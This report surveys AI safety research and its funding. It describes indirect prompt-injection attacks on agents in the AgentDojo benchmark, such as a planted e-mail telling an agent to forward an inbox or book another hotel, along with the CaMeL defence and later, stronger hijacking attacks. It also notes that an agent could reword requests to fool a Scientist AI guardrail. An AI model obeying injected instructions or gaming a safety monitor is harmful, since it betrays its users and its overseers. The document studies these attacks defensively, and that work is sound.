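A user might ask an agent to summarise her e-mail when one of the messages contains an instruction to forward her whole inbox to an unknown address. The model receives her request and the message as one stretch of text, so it has to work out which parts are instructions and which are only data. Sometimes it follows the instruction in the message. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

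The attacker needs access only to something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared file, not to the user's computer or the model. In Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, Tramèr said that models had become better at distinguishing instructions from data but were "still very, very far from being reliable".

### The AgentDojo test

In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built four simulated workplaces with fake data and working tools. They wrote ordinary tasks for a user and harmful goals for an attacker, then paired every task with every goal within each workplace.

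| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (e-mail, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (workplace messages, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| **Total** | **74** | **97** | **27** | **629** |

In one travel task, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while one attacker wants the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris. The agent could book both hotels, either one or neither, so a single score would hide a lot. AgentDojo reports three:

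- Usefulness without attacks is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent solves when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of security cases in which it solves the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- The attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

An agent that refuses every request has the best possible attack success rate, 0%, but it also scores 0% for usefulness. Ordinary software works out the scores by checking the simulated inbox, bookings or bank account afterwards. Debenedetti and colleagues didn't want a language model as the judge, because an attack that worked on the agent might also work on the judge.

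No model in the first tests solved more than 66% of the tasks, even without attacks. Under the most effective version of the group's standard attack, GPT-4o carried out the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's introduction, which gives a success rate below 25% against the best agents. More capable models were often easier to attack, since a weak model may try to carry out the attacker's task and fail.

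One simple defence reduced attackers' success rate to 7.5% by having the agent choose the tools it would need, and give up the rest, before reading any outside data. An agent that only has to summarise e-mails, for example, can do without the tool for sending them. But in 17% of the cases, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues suggested that such cases might need stricter separation between the part of an agent that plans and the parts that read untrusted text.

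### How CaMeL works

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) follows that suggestion and builds on a 2023 design by the programmer Simon Willison. In a blog post about the system, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting. The document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes.

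1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not an AI model, runs the program. It fetches the notes without showing them to the planning model.
3. A separate, quarantined model reads the notes and returns the name and the address. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the notes tell it to do.
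4. The interpreter labels both values as coming from the notes. Anything that the program derives from them gets the same label. Labels can also record who may read a piece of data.
5. Before sending the document, the interpreter checks the address and its label against a set of rules. If the user already trusts the address, the document goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask her to approve it.

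If someone has tampered with the notes, an instruction to delete the user's files has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files. Replacing Bob's address with a stranger's is more dangerous, because the program does send a document to whatever address it finds. Willison's original design kept the two models apart but didn't track where values came from, so it would have sent the document to the stranger, whereas CaMeL stops at the unknown address.

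CaMeL never relies on a model to detect suspicious text, which Willison considers its main advantage. A filter that catches 99% of attacks is of little use in security, because attackers will search for the remaining 1%.

### What the protection costs

In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) report that, without attacks, GPT-4o solved 83.0% of AgentDojo's tasks with no defence and 53.6% with CaMeL, a drop of about 29 percentage points. They measured the undefended agent themselves but took CaMeL's result from its developers because they couldn't fully reproduce it. Under attack, CaMeL apparently didn't make the agent less useful. The undefended agent solved 50.0% of the tasks and the agent with CaMeL solved 54.5%, while the attack success rate fell from 57.7% to zero.

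Other teams have rerun CaMeL and found similar security but even lower usefulness. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL with 15 mostly small open-weight models, and only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded. The models solved 24.9% of ordinary tasks on average, compared with 59.4% without a defence, and processed more than three times as much text per task.

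CaMeL is hard for small models because the planning model has to write a program that runs. One of the 15 failed to do so in 68% of attempts. Stronger models write better programs, but when Garby, Gordon and Sands reran the banking tasks with recent models in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL was still about twice as useful with its rules switched off. With them on, it blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 18 of 48 attempts at ordinary tasks.

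Much of the loss in banking therefore comes from the rules. One of AgentDojo's tasks is to pay a bill from a text file, and an agent can't do that without acting on untrusted text. A real user could approve such a payment, so the tests may overstate the loss. But someone has to write and maintain the rules, and people who are asked to approve too many actions start approving all of them. Willison says CaMeL's developers acknowledge both problems.

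### Where the guarantee ends

CaMeL can't detect false information in a document. If a user asks the agent to pay whatever she owes according to a file, and an attacker has swapped the file, the payment still matches her request. CaMeL's developers exclude such cases from what it is designed to prevent. A dishonest hotel review could also affect a recommendation.

CaMeL's tracking of information also has gaps. Garby and colleagues showed that private data can sometimes leak without its label when it affects which steps a program runs, even if the program never copies the data directly. CaMeL has no mathematical proof that rules out such leaks, and its developers call formalising the system a "crucial direction" for later work. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs, but two of 1,296 attacks still succeeded. In both, the agent followed payment instructions from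 a file that the attacker had replaced.

The protection can also fail when agents delegate work to one another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that text one agent treats as untrusted can reach another as an instruction, even if both use CaMeL. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never when the agents also kept instructions and untrusted data apart in their messages to each other. The extra protection made the agents less useful, but the loss was smaller with stronger models.

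### Who uses AgentDojo, and what critics say

Government testers have used and improved AgentDojo. Their tests showed that an agent could resist most known attacks and still be vulnerable to new ones, as KataGo was. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for that model, the best of which succeeded 81% of the time, according to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

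CAISI also objected that AgentDojo runs each attack only once, while a real attacker can keep trying. For five harmful goals, trying each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. CAISI fixed bugs in AgentDojo and added new goals, such as stealing a user's files in bulk. ETH's version now includes most of the bug fixes, according to *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which CAISI published under its former name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The British government's public collection of AI tests also includes AgentDojo (Inspect Evals, *AgentDojo*).

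Companies also use the test. Google DeepMind's researchers used it for CaMeL, and the software firm ServiceNow used it in a study by Bhagwatkar and colleagues. They are the test's strongest critics, and found bugs, flawed scoring and attacks that were too weak. To show this, they had a second language model remove suspicious text from everything the agent's tools returned. With GPT-4o, this filter stopped every attack in the test, and the agent still solved 74.1% of ordinary tasks, far more than with CaMeL.

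The filter scores better than CaMeL here, but it relies on a model to recognise attacks, and a cleverer attack might get past it. A score of 0% on AgentDojo therefore doesn't show that an agent is safe. CaMeL's design is a stronger argument for it than its score.

Even CaMeL's score needs some interpretation. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 banking cases and found that in 97, the attacker needs an action that the user's task would never involve. Fixing the plan in advance is generally enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 cases do much to test the rules about data.

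AgentDojo's tasks may also be too predictable. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested defences on tasks that require an agent to adapt as it goes. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, solved about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53.4% of the new ones, and the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 9.0%. Tasks that require adapting are a particular concern for CaMeL, because it commits to a plan before seeing the data.

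Debenedetti and colleagues expected attacks to improve, so they built AgentDojo to let others add tasks, attacks and defences. A university group is well placed to maintain such a test because it doesn't sell the models, but it is less independent when it tests its own defences. Debenedetti is the first author of both the AgentDojo and CaMeL papers, which makes the reruns by other teams especially valuable.

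### Who supplied what

AgentDojo was mostly a university project. All six authors were at ETH, and three of them also worked at Invariant Labs. They needed no access to any model's parameters and reached most of the models through the companies' public interfaces. Rate limits kept them from studying Claude 3 Opus in depth.

Only two of CaMeL's ten authors, Debenedetti and Tramèr, appear on the Zurich group's list. Splitting credit equally among authors, as Strauss and colleagues did in their count of safety papers, gives ETH at most a fifth. Willison called CaMeL a Google DeepMind paper. Schmidt Sciences, which paid for researchers' time and computing, credits Tramèr and unnamed "collaborators" without mentioning Google.

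Google DeepMind probably contributed people more than secret technology, since CaMeL works with other companies' models and needs no retraining. The terms of the collaboration aren't clear from the published work, including whether Google could have delayed or blocked the paper. The team published in March 2025 and released its code, which allowed other researchers to find CaMeL's weaknesses.

The work has since continued with other partners. Ilia Shumailov, CaMeL's second author, is now at the start-up AI Sequrity Company. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), he, Tramèr and colleagues at Cambridge and Toronto adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. None of the paper's nine authors lists Google as an affiliation. They report that the protected agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.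 A misleading web page could still steer the agents towards the wrong choice among those the plan allowed.

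## Leaving the university: LawZero, Transluce, FAR.AI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Sam Bowman, Aleksander Madry and Anca Dragan took leave from their universities to work at AI companies. Others started non-profits. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal founded LawZero, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley co-founded Transluce, and Adam Gleave, a graduate of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, co-founded FAR.AI. The Future of Humanity Institute remained part of Oxford until the university closed it in 2024.

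### Why Bengio founded LawZero

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and founded Mila, the Montréal institute that came second in the count of conference safety papers. After trying ChatGPT in early 2023, he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking companies to pause work on their most powerful models for six months, which they did not do. *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that Bengio then concluded that warnings weren't enough, and began work on a safer kind of model in spring 2024. Mila incubated the project. It became a non-profit corporation, LawZero, in May 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026), and launched publicly that June.

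LawZero's work was too big for an ordinary university group. It had about 40 employees by July 2026. Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, who used to run a building-management start-up, hoped to have 100 within a year and eventually well over 300.

An AI company could also have given Bengio staff and computers, but LawZero has said it is a non-profit "to ensure it is insulated from market and government pressures", BetaKit reported. Bengio also disagrees with the companies' efforts to build agents that can plan and act on their own in almost any task, because he thinks such agents could escape human control.

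### A model that estimates instead of acting

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would estimate how likely statements are to be true and have no goals of its own. It could help scientists, help researchers build smarter AI safely, and check the actions that AI agents propose. They argued for it without equations, and Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) later supplied the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

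Bengio and colleagues think ordinary training can give a language model goals that nobody chose. Like Russell, they suspect that a model trained to imitate people can pick up their desire to survive. Training on human ratings may then teach it to influence its users.

The core of Scientist AI, the Predictor, would learn from records of who claimed what. If a manufacturer advertises that a battery lasts 20 hours, the training data would record that the manufacturer made the claim. The Predictor would have to estimate the probability of a separate statement, that the battery really lasts 20 hours.

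Suppose the probability that a manufacturer's advertised claim is true starts at 30%, and the manufacturer would make the claim with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.6 if it were false. By Bayes' rule, the advertisement raises the probability to (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6), or about 39%, so it is weak evidence. A model trained to imitate advertisements would repeat the claim. Only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations would enter the data as facts.

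The developers also must not reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. A forecasting system rewarded whenever its forecasts came true might learn to predict bank runs, because the prediction could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The Predictor would train on a fixed dataset, and its developers couldn't choose between two versions by comparing how well they performed after release. They could record what the depositors did, but only as data for a later training run.

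### One screening decision

Suppose an AI agent at a clinic is about to delete an old folder to free up disk space. The guardrail, software that checks the agent's actions, uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the clinic is to lose patients' records this month if the agent deletes the folder.

A component called the Explainer generates the hypothesis that the folder holds the only copy of the records. The Predictor gives this a probability of 10%. The probability of losing records is 20% if the hypothesis is true and 0.1% if it is false. The overall probability is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 2.1%.

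The guardrail then compares this with the risk of doing nothing, here 0.1%. It converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), and blocks the action if the difference is greater than a threshold *α*, here 1.

| Proposal | Probability of harm | Log-odds | Increase over doing nothing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10% | −6.91 | 0 | |
| Delete the folder | 2.09% | −3.85 | 3.06 | Block |
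| Copy the folder, then delete it | 0.14% | −6.57 | 0.34 | Allow |

Copying the folder first makes it very unlikely (0.2%) that the agent is deleting the only copy. When the guardrail blocks an action, the system can switch to a safe fallback, such as asking a member of staff.

With *α* at 1, an action can raise the odds of harm by a factor of up to about 2.7. The rule would therefore block an action that raised the risk of a disaster from one in a million to one in 100,000, but allow one that raised it from 40% to 60%. A separate limit on the total probability would block the second action. The 2025 proposal described a simpler check of this kind, in which people decide how much risk they will tolerate.

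### The proof and its assumptions

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if it would let through too much serious harm even with the guardrail in place. They prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. They group randomly initialised Predictors by how well they meet the training objective, and *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

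They expect *R* to be tiny because a major harm would usually need many wrong judgments that fit together. If a plot needs ten approvals and a random Predictor has a 1% chance of wrongly giving each one, the chance of all ten is 10⁻²⁰, assuming the errors are independent. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training rewards the Predictor for causing harm.

The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. A Predictor that didn't recognise one type of attack might approve all ten steps for the same reason, and the chance would then be closer to 1%. KataGo had this kind of blind spot and lost to the same trick in game after game. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data or computing, so the theorem offers little protection against them. They also argue that *C* and *R* are small without measuring either.

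Another worry is that a capable Predictor might develop goals anyway, since survival and power are useful for almost any purpose, including making accurate predictions. Bengio and colleagues reply that training would never reward it for steering events, and that reporting the honest probability is the single best solution to the training objective. They need the theorem because real training doesn't fully reach that solution.

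The Predictor might also contain information that it doesn't report. To address this, the researchers make its slower reasoning pass through written statements, such as the one about the only copy, whose probabilities have to be consistent with one another. They admit that this can't reveal information the system can't put into words.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) bears on the same problem. It distinguishes saying what is true from saying what one believes, and argues that an agent rewarded for true answers may still be dishonest in situations unlike its training. Because the argument is about agents, it is a problem for Scientist AI mainly if the Predictor turns out to have goals after all.

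The safety argument doesn't cover adversarial queries or prompt injection, which is its most worrying gap for a guardrail. An agent seeking approval for a harmful action could keep rewording its request until the Predictor misjudged it, as attackers do to defeat other defences. Screening untrustworthy agents is one of Scientist AI's main purposes.

Bengio and colleagues set out what the software that sorts claims from facts must do, but they don't provide a finished algorithm. They say researchers still have to check whether the Predictor can judge facts reliably in subjects where nearly all its data are claims. Their paper contains proofs and arguments but no experiments, so it can't show how many dangerous actions a working guardrail would catch or how many harmless ones it would block. Several outside teams have measured both for CaMeL.

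### Up to CAD 300 million

LawZero launched with US$30 million and had more than US$35 million by August 2025, when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In July 2026, the chip-maker Nvidia donated computing resources.

Canada and Germany promised LawZero far more on 16 September 2026. BetaKit reported that LawZero had "secured" CAD 300 million, but LawZero (2026) announced "up to" that amount, so the final amount could be lower. The money is for more researchers and computing. LawZero plans its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the Canadian companies Hypertec and 5C, and will open an office in Berlin.

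This funding is in tension with the reason LawZero gave for being a non-profit. The Canadian and German governments could soon be its largest funders by a wide margin, and ministers from both countries welcomed the funding as a gain for their own country's technological sovereignty. A government that wants a national alternative to American AI may not be willing to wait through ten years of theoretical work.

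LawZero also plans to sell products, probably starting with a guardrail that attaches to other companies' models. Ramadori told Patriquin that his staff would still celebrate if those models became so safe that nobody bought LawZero's product. But an organisation with 300 employees would then need another source of income.

LawZero remains close to Mila. Its office is on the second floor of Mila's headquarters, and many of its researchers are connected to the institute. According to his website, Yoshua Bengio is still a full professor at the Université de Montréal and Mila's scientific adviser. Hypertec and 5C are also partners with Mila in a research computing project.

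Work on Scientist AI has largely moved from Mila to LawZero, judging by the affiliations listed on its two papers. Twelve of the 13 authors on the February 2025 paper listed Mila as an affiliation. On the July 2026 paper, only three of 16 did, while ten listed LawZero. Most of the others were at Arb Research, a consultancy that reviews the field each year.

### Transluce and FAR.AI

Steinhardt co-founded Transluce, which launched in October 2024, and kept his post at Berkeley. His SCAI profile describes Transluce as a non-profit laboratory that makes open-source tools for studying the most advanced models. One of these tools, Monitor, uses AI to help people understand and steer the calculations inside a language model. Transluce also works with universities, companies and governments on public standards for deploying AI.

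Such tools might need a non-profit. Like the code that Berkeley's centre hired engineers to look after, they need maintenance that doctoral students have little reason to do. A company such as OpenAI, where Steinhardt had worked, could pay for this maintenance. But a company has less reason to give outsiders good tools for finding faults in its products, and people would trust it less to help write the standards for judging those products.

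Gleave had no professorship to keep. After finishing his doctorate at Berkeley, he left to run FAR.AI instead of taking a postdoc, the usual next step for aspiring professors. FAR.AI's research on defending Go programs required a lot of engineering, and the result was discouraging.

FAR.AI continued to work with university researchers. Their joint paper on attacking KataGo, a Go-playing program, passed peer review and appeared at ICML.

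### The closure at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 with money from James Martin, a technology entrepreneur. The institute was meant to last three years. It studied long-term risks to humanity and hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, before most universities took the subject seriously. Jan Leike worked there before helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

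In its early years the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant projects to cover costs. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* changed that. Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, and the institute had about 40 staff at its peak. The 2018 grant came from the largest donation in the Faculty of Philosophy's history, but the institute left a large part of it unspent.

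Anders Sandberg (2024), one of Bostrom's first hires, blames the faculty in the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. He writes that the faculty had too few administrators to handle the institute's hiring, and that from 2020 it froze both hiring and fundraising. Staff invented a unit of bureaucracy called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which is how many it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

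Most of the junior researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty said it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The university has said much less about the closure. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. The university also acknowledged the institute's contribution and said it expected researchers elsewhere at Oxford to continue the work. It told the student newspaper Cherwell that the decision had been difficult. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

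*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Tom Ough, reports complaints about both the institute and the university. Staff annoyed the university by travelling without risk assessments and using Gmail instead of the official e-mail system. The faculty once had to keep paying for a visitor's SIM card that nobody had cancelled. In 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the institute's programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter saying that Bostrom delegated badly and had put his own research ahead of relations with the university.

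In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist e-mail he had written in 1996. The university suspended him, then concluded in August that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university told him the e-mail had nothing to do with the institute's closure.

Sandberg concedes that the institute neglected university politics and failed to reorganise as it grew. This makes his account more believable, though he is a former member giving his side of a dispute. The Global Priorities Institute, which also worked on big questions but looked more like an ordinary academic unit, was still running in the same faculty when Ough wrote in November 2024. The faculty could evidently tolerate an unusual institute for a long time, but perhaps not one that had grown larger than the faculty and employed mostly non-philosophers.

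The institute's leaders considered leaving Oxford but valued the connection too much. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. The institute's largest team, which studied AI governance, left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

### What the founders gained and gave up

A non-profit can set its own salaries and hire faster than a university. The Future of Humanity Institute had to use Oxford's pay scales even when donors were generous. Early in the pandemic, a funder offered to pay for a larger version of the institute's COVID-19 forecasting project, partly to hire outside software engineers, but the university's procedures made the grant too difficult to accept and the project wasn't expanded. LawZero can hire engineers directly, and with its own computing it won't have to compete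 with researchers in other fields for time on a public machine.

Non-profits don't award doctorates, so they depend on universities to train most of their researchers. Bengio and Steinhardt can still teach and supervise students as professors, but a non-profit's leaders can do this only while some of them hold university posts.

Leaving is also much less risky for a professor who can go back. Bengio and Steinhardt kept their university posts, while most of their employees have no such job to return to. Few of those employees would have had tenure at a university, though. The Oxford institute hired researchers on contracts of two or three years, and Sandberg estimates it offered extensions to only about 30% of them.

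The loss of academic scrutiny may matter most for LawZero, because its case for safety rests on a long mathematical argument with disputable assumptions, which needs checking by critics who have no stake in the answer. LawZero's employees don't need papers to earn tenure, and a product team has less reason to wait for a reviewer who doubts a theorem. University researchers could do much of the checking if LawZero publishes enough detail and enough of those researchers are independent of Mila.

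Neither universities nor independent nonprofits guarantee stability. LawZero would have to shrink its plans if either government withdrew its support, while a professor who loses a grant still has a salary. But Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute even though the institute had money it wasn't able to spend. As an independent charity, it could have kept hiring, though it would have had to handle its own administration.

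## Who pays: foundations, governments and companies

Most university groups, unlike the Future of Humanity Institute, are short of money, and many depend on programmes that fund dozens of researchers at once. In 2022 Open Philanthropy itself chose the recipients of one such programme. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) then accepted some of Open Philanthropy's money for its own Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme but kept control of the awards. Britain's Alignment Project pools money from governments, charities and AI companies.

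| | Open Philanthropy's 2022 call | SLES, first round | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $16.6 million | $10.9 million | Over £27 million |
| Awards | 24 named researchers | 11 projects | 60 projects |
| Average | $690,000 | $990,000 | £450,000 |
| Who decided | The foundation | NSF | UK AI Security Institute |

### Open Philanthropy's 2022 call

Open Philanthropy invited applications for funding to study alignment in deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind modern AI. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) sorts the recipients by research direction.

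| Research direction | Recipients | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful and honest AI | 8 | He He (NYU), David Krueger (then at Cambridge) |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 | Sam Bowman (NYU), Yoav Artzi (Cornell) |
| Interpretability | 6 | David Bau (Northeastern), Roger Grosse (Toronto) |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 2 | Michael Wellman (Michigan) |
| Other | 1 | Chelsea Finn (Stanford) |

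All but one worked at universities or similar institutes. The exception was Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

The average award would have funded the hypothetical group from the first section for about 17 months at Harvard's overhead rate, or 25 months if the foundation capped overhead at 10%.

Six of the recipients lead or co-lead groups in this report's table of 21, and Bau later won NSF funding for his shared computing service. But the foundation chose people who already looked promising, so it is hard to say how much the money contributed to their later success. The foundation also took the risk that recipients would move, as Bowman and Krueger later did.

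Open Philanthropy also made grants to individual professors. In January 2024 it recommended $1 million over two years for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas at Harvard, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024). The two professors wanted to know how far language models have developed internal representations of the user and of themselves. For instance, a model might have inferred that the user is a child without saying so.

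Open Philanthropy also lists smaller grants of $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell, $596,200 for a Yale project on how persuasive language models are, and $74,132 for a University of Minnesota test of how well models can automate legal work. The Minnesota test measures what models can do, which is useful for forecasting risks but doesn't make any model safer.

The grants continued after the foundation became Coefficient Giving. In December 2025 Pascal Poupart at Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi at Carleton received $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer and more reliable, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). Coefficient Giving also funds CoRe Safe AI, the Carnegie Mellon centre, which would have struggled to get money from the NSF programme.

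### What the National Science Foundation asked for

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two rounds, in 2023 and 2024, for research on the safety of systems with a machine-learning part, such as a car that uses a neural network to read road signs. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. "Foundation" projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, and "Synergy" projects up to $1.5 million over four.

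NSF returned any proposal without review if it lacked one of four sections. Suppose a professor wanted to build a delivery robot that shares the pavement with pedestrians. The application would need to cover:

1. Components. A neural network spots people in the camera images, and ordinary software applies the brakes.
2. Rationale. The robot should finish 99.9% of its trips without hitting anyone, because it is heavy enough to injure a child.
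3. Safety plan. The professor assumes daylight and dry ground, and describes software that checks how often the robot meets its target in those conditions.
4. Validation. The team simulates thousands of trips and then tests a prototype. A Synergy project has to include experiments on an actual system.

NSF wanted safety "end to end", meaning for the whole robot, which is a demanding standard. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and the brakes fail once in 10,000 times, the risk in each encounter is at most 0.001 + 0.0001, or 0.0011. Over a trip with 20 encounters, the total risk could reach 2.2%. To be sure of meeting the target of 0.1% per trip, the team has to get the risk down to one in 20,000 per encounter. The network's miss rate alone is about 20 times higher than that.

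A proposal that aimed only to make the network more accurate was out of scope. Research on securing systems against adversaries was also out of scope, which excluded much of what Zico Kolter's group at Carnegie Mellon does. CoRe Safe AI studies dangers that today's systems don't yet show, so it would have trouble with the fourth section.

NSF picked the reviewers and chose the winners, so Open Philanthropy had little say in the outcome. Its staff could observe the review process and read the anonymous reviews, but they couldn't take part in a proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF agreed to give them information from the projects' annual and final reports.

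### The awards and the federal cuts

In the first round NSF funded 11 projects, two more than it had planned. Eight were about autonomous machines, power systems or reinforcement learning. A Princeton team, for example, set out to build a supervisor that monitors a self-driving car or home robot and intervenes when the machine is about to act unsafely. Researchers at Virginia wanted to generate rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, and then fix the software.

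Only two of the 11 were about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois. The second round included at least one more. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reports that Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois received $800,000 to monitor, improve and certify the large models that chatbots run on.

The investigators met at the University of Pennsylvania in February 2025. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025) by Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, most came from control theory, formal methods or the study of computer-controlled machines, so the organisers also invited machine-learning and language researchers. One of the four working groups discussed attacks and defences, the subject NSF had ruled out.

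Alur and colleagues argue that AI companies give safety a lower priority because it is hard to profit from, and that governments should therefore fund academics to study it. Many people at the workshop had such grants, so they had a stake in the argument. The argument also fits poorly with a count by Strauss and colleagues, who found that companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did. It is more convincing for robots and power grids, which chatbot companies have less reason to study.

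NSF's page for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* now marks the programme as archived. NSF had planned only two rounds, so the archiving doesn't by itself show that the Trump administration ended the programme. Under the administration, NSF had cancelled nearly 2,000 other grants midway by November 2025 and reinstated 420, according to The Guardian (2025), citing Grant Witness, a non-profit that tracks the cancellations.

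Computer science lost relatively little in the NSF's grant terminations. Grant Witness' *NSF Summary* lists 85 terminated grants in the agency's computing directorate, worth $44.6 million. That is about 7% of the value of all the terminations in the summary, while education grants account for more than half.

The AI projects that lost funding were mostly of another kind. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions research on using AI to reduce bias in medical information and on helping people recognise deepfakes. The White House proposed keeping AI research funding at its current level in 2026, according to WBHM's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. Groups studying whether robots will crash were probably less likely to lose funding than those studying bias in models.

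Some SLES projects may not have survived. Grant Witness (2026) counted 19 new terminations in April and May, and warned that suspensions such as those at Berkeley don't appear in public grant records. Berkeley is a partner in two of the first-round projects, and it isn't clear whether the suspensions affected either.

At least some of the money should last until 2027. CPS-VO, an online hub for research on computer-controlled machines, lists a 2024 award that runs until September 2027. GrantEngine, a commercial database, lists another that ends in July that year, for tests on a fleet of miniature self-driving cars. After that, researchers who built their plans around the programme will need another funder, because NSF has no third round.

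### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to design one that doesn't try. Yoshua Bengio's guardrail addresses the first, and his Predictor, which is supposed to have no goals, addresses the second.

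UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is about 7% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. Most rejections came in the first cut, which may have been hasty. The institute's published timetable left one week between the deadline and the first-stage results. If the institute kept to it, its assessors went through more than 100 applications a day.

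Each shortlisted team then had four weeks to work with a research sponsor on improving its proposal's budget, plan and "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would make AI safer. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the final proposals.

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using companies' models and regular advice from one of the institute's researchers. The advice may help an economist who has never trained a language model as much as the money does.

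The winners are in eight countries, and many are newcomers. None of the university researchers whom the institute and its Canadian partner highlighted in their announcements leads any of the 21 groups in this report's table. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT study incentives and information. They want to work out what an AI system should remember and forget, a choice that designers of human institutions never had.

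In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced the first Alignment Project awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and said a second round would open that summer. By August, the institute had said on its website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Alignment Project therefore looks more like a single large payment to universities than a steady source of income.

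### Measuring failures that tests never see

Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has one of four Canadian grants from the Alignment Project. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays each recipient CAD 165,000 for one year, with a possible second year, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026). This amount is enough to fund roughly one postdoc.

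Jiang wants to measure failures so rare that ordinary tests miss them. Amii (2026), Alberta's machine-learning institute, says she will use statistical tools from other fields that deal with rare events.

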